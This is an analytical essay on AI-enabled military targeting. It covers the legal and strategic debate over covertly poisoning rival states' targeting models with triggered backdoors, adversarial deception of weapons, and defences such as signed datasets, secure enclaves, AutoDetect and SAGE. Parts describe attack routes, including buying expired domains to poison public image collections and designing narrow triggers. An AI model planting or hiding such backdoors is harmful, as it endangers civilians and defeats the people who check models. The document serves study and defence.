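Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more, and rated its own reliability as high. US-Soviet relations were already very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow, had to judge the warning and report it to his superiors.

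Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, because a real first strike would involve hundreds. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and several minutes passed before he could be sure that no missiles were coming.

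The cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol explained in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2000 that around the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up so that the clouds reflected light into the sensor. The software misidentified the reflections as rocket engines. In this field's terms, this was an accidental evasion error that produced a false target.

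The evidence does not support the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war on his own. He could not launch anything, and much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and the radars would still have shown nothing. But he would have removed one check at a time when the leadership was unusually ready to expect an American attack.

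Petrov's best argument for doubting the alarm, that five missiles were absurdly few for an attack, would not work against a competent enemy. A software fault would not necessarily produce a believable number, but someone who planted false data could make the system show hundreds. The ground radars would have offered better protection, because an enemy who had corrupted only the satellite feed could not have made warheads appear on radar. A person who questions the output is most useful when they have an independent source to check and time to wait for it.

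### War provoked by a third party

A third state or a terrorist group might try to provoke a war between two rivals, A and B. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war and worried that a small nuclear power could draw the United States and the Soviet Union into one. James Johnson, a scholar of military AI, revived the idea in a 2021 article on AI and autonomy. The third party could plant evidence in A's targeting system that B was moving its missiles into position, or corrupt A's model so that A's weapons hit B's forces. In either case, A and B would suspect each other rather than the third party.

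This is the most speculative of the routes to war, and no known case has led to one. It depends on confusion about who is behind an attack, which hackers have caused before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had guided them. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried forged clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

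Private researchers exposed the forged clues from the Olympics within about a month. Even an investigation that quick would be far too slow for a military crisis. But the instigator would need a crisis already under way, because states don't usually go to war over one unexplained event. It would also have to deceive both intelligence services at once, and it would risk making enemies of two great powers if either found out. The two governments could defeat the scheme with a call on a direct line, provided that each believed the other's denial.

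### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, under an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power by building a far more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each state would know this and hold back. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

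Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this situation largely exists already, because AI companies are easy to infiltrate and large data centres are hard to hide or defend. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps between spying and bombing, and by building data centres away from cities.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that mutual assured destruction deters a state from attacking, whereas this scheme requires a state to attack first to stop a rival's research. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argued that states would need a clearer and earlier red line, since a rival might wait too long to act. The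 political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that spies could miss a breakthrough in software or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. The scheme also worsens the problem Buchanan described, because it encourages states to infiltrate one another's AI projects and relies on each state staying calm when it finds the intruders.

A state can deter a rival's development project by threatening to sabotage it, because the sabotage doesn't depend on surprise. A data centre still needs electricity and chips after its owner has been warned. But a backdoor in a targeting model already in service works only while it stays secret, so a state can't reveal it as a threat without losing it. Corrupting a targeting model is also more dangerous, because it may send a missile to the wrong place or leave an army unable to see threats when it most fears attack, whereas a ruined training run wastes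 money and time.

A saboteur might not be able to confine the damage to a rival's commercial AI, because armed forces adapt commercial models. If a state subtly degraded a rival's next model only to slow its progress, the flawed model might still end up in the rival's military decision-support software. The rival's generals would then have good reason to treat the sabotage as an attack on their forces.

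## Law, restraint and the case for poisoning an enemy's model

A backdoor in an enemy's targeting model is useless as a public threat, but a government might still want one for wartime. In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued in an article for the Lieber Institute that the United States should secretly poison the data on which its rivals train military models. Conti, then a graduate student at the Army's law school, was writing in a personal capacity. There is no public evidence that the US government has adopted his proposal.

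The law on poisoning an enemy's targeting model is unsettled. No court is publicly known to have ruled on any tampering with such a model, so lawyers argue from treaties, expert manuals and hypothetical cases.

### The case for poisoning

Conti expects a poisoned model to misidentify American vehicles or misread terrain. He claims only that poisoning would make errors statistically more likely, an effect that would help most alongside camouflage and decoys. A rival that lost confidence in its models might also decide more slowly.

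The rival might instead keep using the faulty system. Conti expects this of governments that care little about accuracy or law as long as their weapons still cause destruction. He argues that delays, misfires and overcorrections would weaken such a rival anyway. But a misfire can still kill people. Suppose a rival fires each month at 1,000 vehicles that its model has labelled as military, and 20 of them are civilian. If poisoning raises that 20 to 40, the rival wastes 20 more shots a month, all of which hit civilian vehicles.

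Conti also argues that poisoning is cheap, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. This is more plausible for language models than for vehicle detectors, which the TNO researchers could barely corrupt by poisoning 40 percent of the data. He considers a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and the riskiest. To show that such access is possible, he cites military AI writer Paul Scharre's figure that over 90 percent of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. The figure is weak evidence of access to Chinese military laboratories, because people who stay in America are not working in them.

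Conti relies for legal authority on Title 50 of the United States Code, which defines covert action as activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without revealing the American government's role. Conti thinks poisoning fits this definition even in peacetime. The president has to approve covert action in a formal finding, and Congress has to be notified. Intelligence agencies would lead and the Pentagon would supply expertise, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

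His reading of the statute is reasonable. He also relies on a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, but it is weaker support because it mainly regulates how intelligence staff collect and handle information about Americans. In any case, a presidential finding settles only whether American law allows the operation. The target country could still prosecute the people who carried it out, and international law applies separately.

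Conti's proposal depends most on control. He wants planners to target only models with military uses and to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He treats the law of armed conflict as a guide to these choices, though he acknowledges that it isn't binding outside an armed conflict.

One objection is that poisoned data can spread. If American agents corrupted a public image collection, carmakers and hospitals might train on it, and so might the Pentagon. Using an insider to poison a closed military dataset would reduce this risk. Poison that activates only on a narrow trigger would also do little harm in a civilian model that never encountered the trigger. But Conti also recommends gradual poisoning, in which small distortions accumulate into general damage that no trigger confines. American planners also could not easily test the rival's finished model or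 stop the rival from selling it to another army.

Retaliation is another danger, since the United States is also exposed to poisoning. Conti replies that adversaries are already working on such attacks and that the United States should develop defences along with its own weapons. If he is right about the adversaries, American restraint alone would not stop them. But that doesn't show that the United States, which he calls particularly vulnerable, would have the advantage in an exchange of poisoning attacks.

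Conti accepts that a rival whose corrupted weapon killed civilians might blame the United States, especially if it found traces of interference. He recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance, though a campaign that might rebut a false accusation would face one that could be true. He also concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but argues that national security and the safety of American troops justify the risk.

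### The turtles

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Jonathan Kwik uses a story about turtle figurines to ask whether the saboteur shares legal responsibility for such deaths. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns shoot dozens of civilians on their way home from the market, all carrying turtles that a vendor gave away that morning. The enemy, Beta, had made the turtles and covered their shells with a pattern like the one on MIT's printed turtle, which the guns' software read as a rifle.

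Alpha's guns fired the shots, but Alpha had no reason to expect a toy to set them off, and Beta caused the deaths without firing anything. Which side attacked matters because the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) gives the attacker most of the duties to protect civilians. An attacker must aim only at military targets (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take precautions to verify the target and limit the harm. If each side can claim that the other was the attacker, both may fail to carry out these duties.

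Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A plastic turtle or a line of computer code isn't violent in itself, but since cyber operations became common, lawyers have increasingly asked whether an act has violent effects. Many add that whoever carried out the act must have intended or expected those effects, so that an unforeseeable accident doesn't count as an attack.

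Under this approach, Beta attacked the villagers when it handed out the turtles, using Alpha's guns as its weapon. Beta therefore broke the protocol's ban on making civilians the object of attack, and the people responsible might be guilty of a war crime.

### Five strategies

Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) sorts countermeasures into five strategies to deal with less obvious cases, according to what whoever devised them knew and intended. The strategies are legal categories, unlike his six military aims.

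| Strategy | What its author wants | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | Yes, if the author can foresee death, injury or damage |
| False negative | The system overlooks the author's forces | Usually not |
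| Random drop | The system makes more errors of any kind | Only if violent results are foreseeable |

If Beta makes an Alpha drone bomb an Alpha tank, the attack can be lawful because the tank is a legitimate target. But Beta must first consider whether civilians are near the tank, and may have to wait until there are fewer.

Kwik's historical example of an agnostic false positive comes from the Second World War, when British agents sent Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably Britain didn't want those homes destroyed and only meant to draw the bombs away from their military targets. Kwik thinks indifference is no excuse. An army that makes enemy drones falsely detect tanks along a busy street can foresee that some shots will hit people, whether or not it wants them to.

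Making a system miss its targets normally reduces violence, so Kwik finds it hard to call this an attack. Some lawyers might call it one if the loss of military capability were severe enough. Even then, the attacker's duties would be easy to meet, because hiding soldiers from a model puts few civilians at risk.

When tampering causes a random drop in performance, whether it counts as an attack depends on what the side responsible can predict. If Beta degrades a convoy's automatic guns specifically in cities, it can expect them to shoot civilians. If Beta poisons a model that Alpha may use next month in unknown places and conditions, the harm is too uncertain to weigh against a military gain. Kwik therefore considers ordinary poisoning less likely to count as an attack, and a backdoor the most likely, because whoever plants it chooses the error and when it happens.

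This is a problem for Conti, who answers the fear of uncontrolled harm by proposing a precise trigger. If the trigger redirected a rival's fire, that precision would make the United States the attacker. Less specific damage to the model might not, because no one could predict the results, but it would also be harder to keep away from civilians. His proposal is easiest to defend legally when the trigger only hides American vehicles from the rival's system.

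The framework is less helpful for decision-support systems, where a person acts on the output. In his Lieber Institute article, Kwik notes that a poisoned language model giving biased advice isn't the immediate cause of any harm. Lawyers would also have to ask whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice and whether the saboteur could foresee that. Drone swarms raise a different problem, because an enemy can add an intruder that sends the other drones false messages, and neither side may be able to predict what the swarm will do.

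Kwik admits that proving intent after a strike would be hard. He suggests inferring it from the technical evidence, since a backdoor with a specific trigger and a specific result is unlikely to be an accident. But usually only the weapon's owner can examine the model, and an owner accused of killing civilians has a motive to claim sabotage. Kwik writes mainly for armies that want to obey the law and need to know their duties in advance.

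### Deflected and captured weapons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, approaches the same question by looking at how much control the defender has. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he imagines State B firing a missile at State A. If A takes complete control of the missile and uses it to kill B's soldiers, there is a strong argument that A has become the attacker. If A only deflects the missile without choosing a new target, B remains the attacker. Boothby calls his comments preliminary and expects many cases in between to be difficult.

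The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, takes a similar position. Someone who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use in proportion to how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately also becomes responsible. A hacker who merely foresees that it will do so may breach more general duties of care, but the weapon's owner still counts as the attacker.

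Kwik would make the hacker responsible in that last case too. An owner often can't detect an adversarial pattern until the weapon has misfired, so only the person who made the pattern can take precautions. Boothby gives more weight to purpose. In earlier work he compared deflection to a parry in fencing, which turns the blow aside without using the opponent's sword.

The two views differ if Beta hangs patterned banners on buildings so that Alpha's drones waste missiles on those buildings. Beta wants to protect its troops, so Boothby's idea of a parry might cover it. But if the buildings are apartment blocks, Beta knows people are likely to die, and it is an attacker under Kwik's framework. Kwik's answer protects civilians better in this case because only Beta knows what the banners do.

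### Deceiving a machine

Armies may lawfully use ruses, which are deceptions such as camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic. They may not commit perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after falsely claiming a protected status, for example by approaching under a white flag and then opening fire. The ban exists because soldiers tricked this way may stop sparing people who really are surrendering.

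Kwik imagines soldiers wearing sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up and destroy it. A human guard would see armed soldiers in sunglasses, with no red cross.

If lawyers treat the tank as an extension of its owner's will, the soldiers have deceived the owner, which may be perfidy. Kwik prefers the view that only a person can be deceived, since a machine just runs its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger when an operator sees the false label and calls off a strike. The soldiers' intent also matters. They may know that the glasses work but not that the tank's software labels the wearers as Red Cross staff.

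Kwik's preferred reading fits the treaty's language about winning an adversary's confidence, but it could weaken the protection the rule is meant to preserve. If enemies repeatedly exploited the Red Cross label, an army might reprogram its weapons to ignore it, which would endanger real medical staff.

Using real civilians to shield a military target is illegal. Kwik doubts that the ban covers making an enemy's model report dozens of imaginary civilians around an arms depot, because nobody is in danger. He compares the trick to spreading a rumour that families live beside the depot, but accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

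### Precautions on both sides

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the strike if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, given military and humanitarian needs. A commander must make the checks that are reasonably available, but doesn't have to be right. The dispute over the Minab school is about whether the attacker met this standard, since years of satellite images contradicted the database entry. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

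One side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties. Kwik argues that even when Beta counts as the attacker, Alpha must keep monitoring its guns, make them resistant to tampering and step in when they behave dangerously. Alpha is responsible only for problems it could foresee and identify, so it might not be at fault for the first turtle, but it would be at fault if it left the guns running after learning about the pattern. An army that fielded a badly poisoned system might also be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

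Even when its countermeasure isn't an attack, Beta must take constant care to spare civilians, so it may not use a trick that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowd. Whether the countermeasure counts as an attack matters mainly because the proportionality rule, which would require Beta to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, applies only to attacks.

### Legal review of new weapons

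Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out such reviews. The United States carries them out as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the protocol.

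Software that only recommends targets may still need a legal review. Buchan argues that Israel's Lavender is a means of warfare because it helps people identify enemies, even though humans make the final decision. By that test, the Maven Smart System seems to need a review too. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and Maven might not qualify because it serves many weapons and isn't integral to any one of them.

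Tampering makes these reviews less reliable. Buchan lists hacking and evasion among the reasons reviewers struggle with AI, and adds that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". If engineers can't convince reviewers that a system is secure and predictable, the reviewers can refuse to approve it or restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control.

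Buchan thinks an updated system needs a new legal review only if the change is material, such as turning software that guards a network into software that pursues intruders on their own computers. Retraining a vehicle detector on recent images might not count as material under this rule, so a poisoned update could enter service without a lawyer seeing it. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Even if lawyers reviewed every version, they would still depend on engineers to find a backdoor.

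The side that plants the poison may also have to review it as a weapon. Some states, including France and Germany, treat certain damage to data or computer functions as an attack. Buchan argues that, under this view, software that causes such damage can be a weapon.

### Spying and sabotage in peacetime

The rules on attacks apply only once an armed conflict has begun. In peacetime, no general treaty forbids states from spying on one another, though they punish the spies they catch. Copying a rival's model would therefore break the rival's criminal law without clearly breaking international law. Some governments, including France's, say that certain intrusions into networks on their territory violate their sovereignty. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate prohibition on cyber operations.

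Tampering with a model is more serious than spying on it. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between states, and governments usually judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by its effects. Tampering that made a missile kill its own crew could count, while a small loss of accuracy probably would not. An unused backdoor has had no physical effect, so its legal status in peacetime is especially unclear.

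Boothby's Lieber Institute article partly supports Conti. Boothby writes that a state may act to limit another's ability to use AI-enabled force against it, provided that the measures are not forceful and do not harm other countries. He is less certain about a missile deflected into a neighbouring state, and leaves open which government would have broken the Charter. A poisoned model could raise the same question if the rival sold it to a third country and it caused deaths there.

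If war came, the saboteur's government could no longer rely on the peacetime rules. A backdoor planted years earlier would take effect in combat, and activating it against people would have to comply with the rules described above.

### What states have accepted

Governments have made several promises about military AI and computer security. Most concern how a state runs its own systems, and none of the recent ones in the table mentions tampering with another state's targeting model.

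| Agreement | What it covers | Interference with targeting or nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Immediate notice of events that might cause a nuclear war | Names interference with missile-warning systems |
| United Nations cyber norms, 2015 | Secure supply chains and preventing "harmful hidden functions" | Not named, though a backdoor resembles a hidden function |
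| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Testing, legal review and safeguards for a state's own systems | Not named |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Covers the nuclear decision but not interference |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Talks on AI risks and communication about incidents | Not named |

Under the 2015 norms, states should prevent hidden functions in technology that others buy. This is the closest thing to a restraint on Conti's proposal, but the norms are voluntary and governments wrote them with ordinary software in mind. More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 declaration, but China and Russia have not. An early draft included a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

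In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. It therefore does not protect against false information, because a leader who orders a launch after reading a corrupted AI summary has still made the decision.

The newest arrangement dates from President Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's statement uses the term AI throughout, and neither statement defines an incident.

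Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks and recommended that both leaders be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command, though this is not a term of the agreement.

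On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

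Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) contrasts this with the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. So far, the evidence that China accepted a specific military limit comes from one American official, Bessent.

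The Chinese and US armed forces also hold crisis talks, which may be better suited to a problem with a targeting system. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, reports in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid miscalculation. The report doesn't mention AI.

### How anyone could verify a breach

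The US–China arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore compares it with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. The US–China arrangement doesn't limit what either country can build. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

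A promise of human control is hard to check from outside. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether an officer studied a recommendation for ten minutes or clicked "approve" after two seconds. Inspectors could examine logs and watch exercises if governments let them in, but a state could still change its software after they left.

A ban on tampering would be easy to break secretly. The victim would have to show that its model contained a planted fault and that a particular government was responsible. To prove the fault, it might need to reveal the model, the training data and the trigger, which would help its other enemies. A neutral laboratory could examine the evidence in confidence, but both sides would have to trust it. Poison in a public dataset would be simpler to demonstrate because anyone could download the files and repeat the training, but this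 would not identify who put it there.

The 1971 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if there is a risk of nuclear war. This avoids the problem of proof, because neither has to name a culprit. The United States and China could extend their incident channel to cover such signs, and each could ask whether the other had seen something similar. A government might still keep quiet in a crisis, since notifying its rival would reveal that its own defences might not be working.

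## Checking data and models before they are used

Developers have to check that a military targeting model is sound, because an army can't learn this from a treaty or incident channel. They can record where the data came from, guard the weights against theft, screen the training images, limit the damage any one image can do, and search the finished model for backdoors.

Nearly all the evidence on these checks comes from tests in which researchers planted the faults themselves. No check is publicly known to have caught a state poisoning a targeting model. The main official advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), gives recommendations but no test results. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

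### Hashes, signatures and component lists

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. An algorithm such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel of an image changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A developer who records a dataset's hash can compute it again before training to check whether the data has changed.

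An intruder who can replace the dataset may be able to replace the recorded hash too. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

NSA recommends that the owner digitally sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. Records of the data and its revisions go into a database that people can add to but can't rewrite undetected, and even cropping an image creates a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developers should stop the run and look for changes. Investigators who found 50 false labels could use these records to learn whether one annotator had entered them all.

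A component list names the datasets, pretrained models and software libraries used to build a model, with their versions and hashes. If someone discovers a backdoor in a public vehicle detector, an army with good lists can quickly find every model it has built on that detector. The lists are only as complete as the information suppliers provide.

Hashes are particularly useful against a cheap attack on public image collections. Some collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed website's domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. NSA estimates that control of enough pictures for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection, COYO-700M. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites research showing that an attacker could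 have bought control of 0.01 percent of such a collection. That would be 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M. If the curators publish a hash for every picture, users can discard any that have changed.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If an annotator labels 250 launchers as fuel trucks and the developer then signs the dataset, every later hash or signature check will pass. The compromised SolarWinds update also carried a genuine signature. NSA advises customers to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest supplier can do so without having noticed the tampering.

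### Guarding weights and hardware

Hashes don't prevent theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original. Owners protect stored weights mainly by encrypting them and restricting access. The NSA recommends AES-256, a standard form of encryption, for data in storage and in transit. But a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so an intruder who controls a running server may be able to copy them from its memory.

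A secure enclave makes model weights harder to steal. It is an isolated part of a computer that decrypts data internally and hides it from the rest of the machine and its administrators. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner can require a signed hash of the enclave's software to confirm that an approved program will receive the weights. Similar checks at start-up can stop a machine from loading an altered model file.

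Researchers have broken several commercial enclaves, in some cases by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. This is a serious weakness for drones, which an enemy can capture and take to a laboratory. Designers can store the key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the case. But a drone that selects targets without a radio link has to carry the key.

Defenders can also limit how quickly data leaves a network. At one megabit a second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte language model but only 13 minutes for a 100-megabyte image detector. Protecting small targeting models therefore depends more on controlling who can open the file. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, recommends keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Armies can follow that advice for large models on central servers,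 but not for detectors installed on hundreds of drones.

Owners can make a model harder to copy by limiting queries and showing users only the label, without its confidence score. But analysts then lose a warning that the model is unsure.

### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues, whose poisoned vehicle detectors performed badly, also built AutoDetect, a tool for finding poisoned images before training. It needs only the images, so it works with any model. AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The network learns to rebuild ordinary scenes well and tends to do worse on anything unusual, such as a colourful square pasted onto a photograph of a tank.

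Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. For each new image, AutoDetect measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version at every pixel, then averages these differences over small squares called slices. The main test used slices 25 pixels wide on images 320 pixels wide. Moving the slice one pixel at a time gave 87,616 overlapping positions. AutoDetect finds the slice with the largest average error and compares that error with those normally found in clean images. If the error is above a chosen threshold, AutoDetect flags the image.

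A low threshold catches more poisoned images but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of poisoned images caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarises the result:

area under the curve = P(score of a random poisoned image > score of a random clean image)

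Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect screen scores 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles and 0.965 on MS COCO. Another method, PAD, scored 0.902 on the vehicles but only 0.633 on MS COCO. Three methods designed to spot defects in factory products did no better than guessing on MS COCO, probably because they are designed for normal images that all look much the same.

These scores apply to a patch exactly as wide as the slice. On MS COCO, the score fell to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel patch. Using 15-pixel slices raised the score for the 15-pixel patch to 0.831, but the defender would have to guess the patch size or run several screens. AutoDetect also had more trouble with a picture of a banana on a white background than with a high-contrast chessboard.

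Liezenga and colleagues doubt that very small patches can poison a detector, but their attack data are inconclusive. The smallest patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 with 30 percent of the data poisoned, though false labels may explain that result. They didn't test whether a detector trained on the screened images would be free of the backdoor, or whether AutoDetect can find a printed patch photographed outdoors.

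### Why most alarms would be false

Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on collections that contained every image twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half of the images were poisoned. A real attacker would poison far fewer, and a much larger share of AutoDetect's alarms would then be false.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, and a screen catches 95 percent of the poisoned ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. These rates are close to the best results for AutoDetect, which classified 95 percent of images correctly on VOC2007, another public collection. The table compares a half-poisoned collection with one containing 250 poisoned images.

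| | Half poisoned | 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images caught | 47,500 | About 238 |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 2,500 | About 4,988 |
| Total alarms | 50,000 | About 5,200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95% | 4.5% |

The screen is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there are 399 clean images for every poisoned one, so even a low error rate produces thousands of false alarms. Typically, about one in 20 flagged images would have a patch, so an engineer who expected the alarms to be reliable might conclude after a few clean images that the screen was broken.

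The screen would still save a lot of work. At a minute per image, checking the flagged images would take about 87 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for the whole collection. The developers could instead discard all 5,200 flagged images and lose only about 5 percent of their data. But the clean images that a screen flags are unusual, and a military model may need those most. If the screen removed every photograph of a new camouflage pattern, the finished model might fail to recognise it.

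About 12 poisoned images would get through, which may be too few for the backdoor to work. When Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. Nobody has established a similar minimum for vehicle detectors.

### Poison that people can't see

People can check AutoDetect's alarms because a patch is visible. They do much worse with the faint changes used in clean-label poisoning. In a study cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86 percent of the correctly labeled poisoned images.

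This also makes it hard to obtain a trustworthy sample. Many screens compare new data with a reference set that the defender believes is clean. Han and colleagues report that the same study found five such defences failed when less than 1 percent of the reference set was poisoned. One did worse than guessing after a single poisoned image got into a set of 100. AutoDetect also uses a reference set, though it was not among the defences they name. Its set for the military vehicles had 99 images, few enough to inspect by hand.

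SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses a small set of images that experts have confirmed as either clean or poisoned. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and SAGE gives a new image i the score

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here gⱼ is 1 if confirmed image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim measures how alike two images are, and τ sets how much weight the closest matches get. An image that resembles the known poison gets a high score. SAGE can work with very few confirmed images because it doesn't train a new model on them.

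Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture without a trigger. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every case, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. It discarded less than 2 percent of the 50,000 training images, so roughly half or more of the discarded images must have been poisoned. That proportion is far higher than in the AutoDetect example, although 1 percent of the training images were poisoned here, four times the share in that example.

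The main difficulty with using SAGE is getting the first confirmed poisoned images. An army that has already caught an attacker could use SAGE to find the rest, but SAGE would help less against an attack that nobody suspects. The published tests used small civilian pictures, and the results may not carry over to aerial photographs.

NSA also suggests adding clean data, which it says makes training more robust if the poisoned examples are few, because the model may "forget" them. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, adding clean data hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Those experiments used language models, so adding clean data might still work for some image detectors, but developers shouldn't rely on it without testing it.

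### Training many models and taking a vote

NSA also suggests combining several models, since poison may affect only some of them. This gives little protection if they all learn from the same poisoned data. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland described deep partition aggregation, a version with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every new image.

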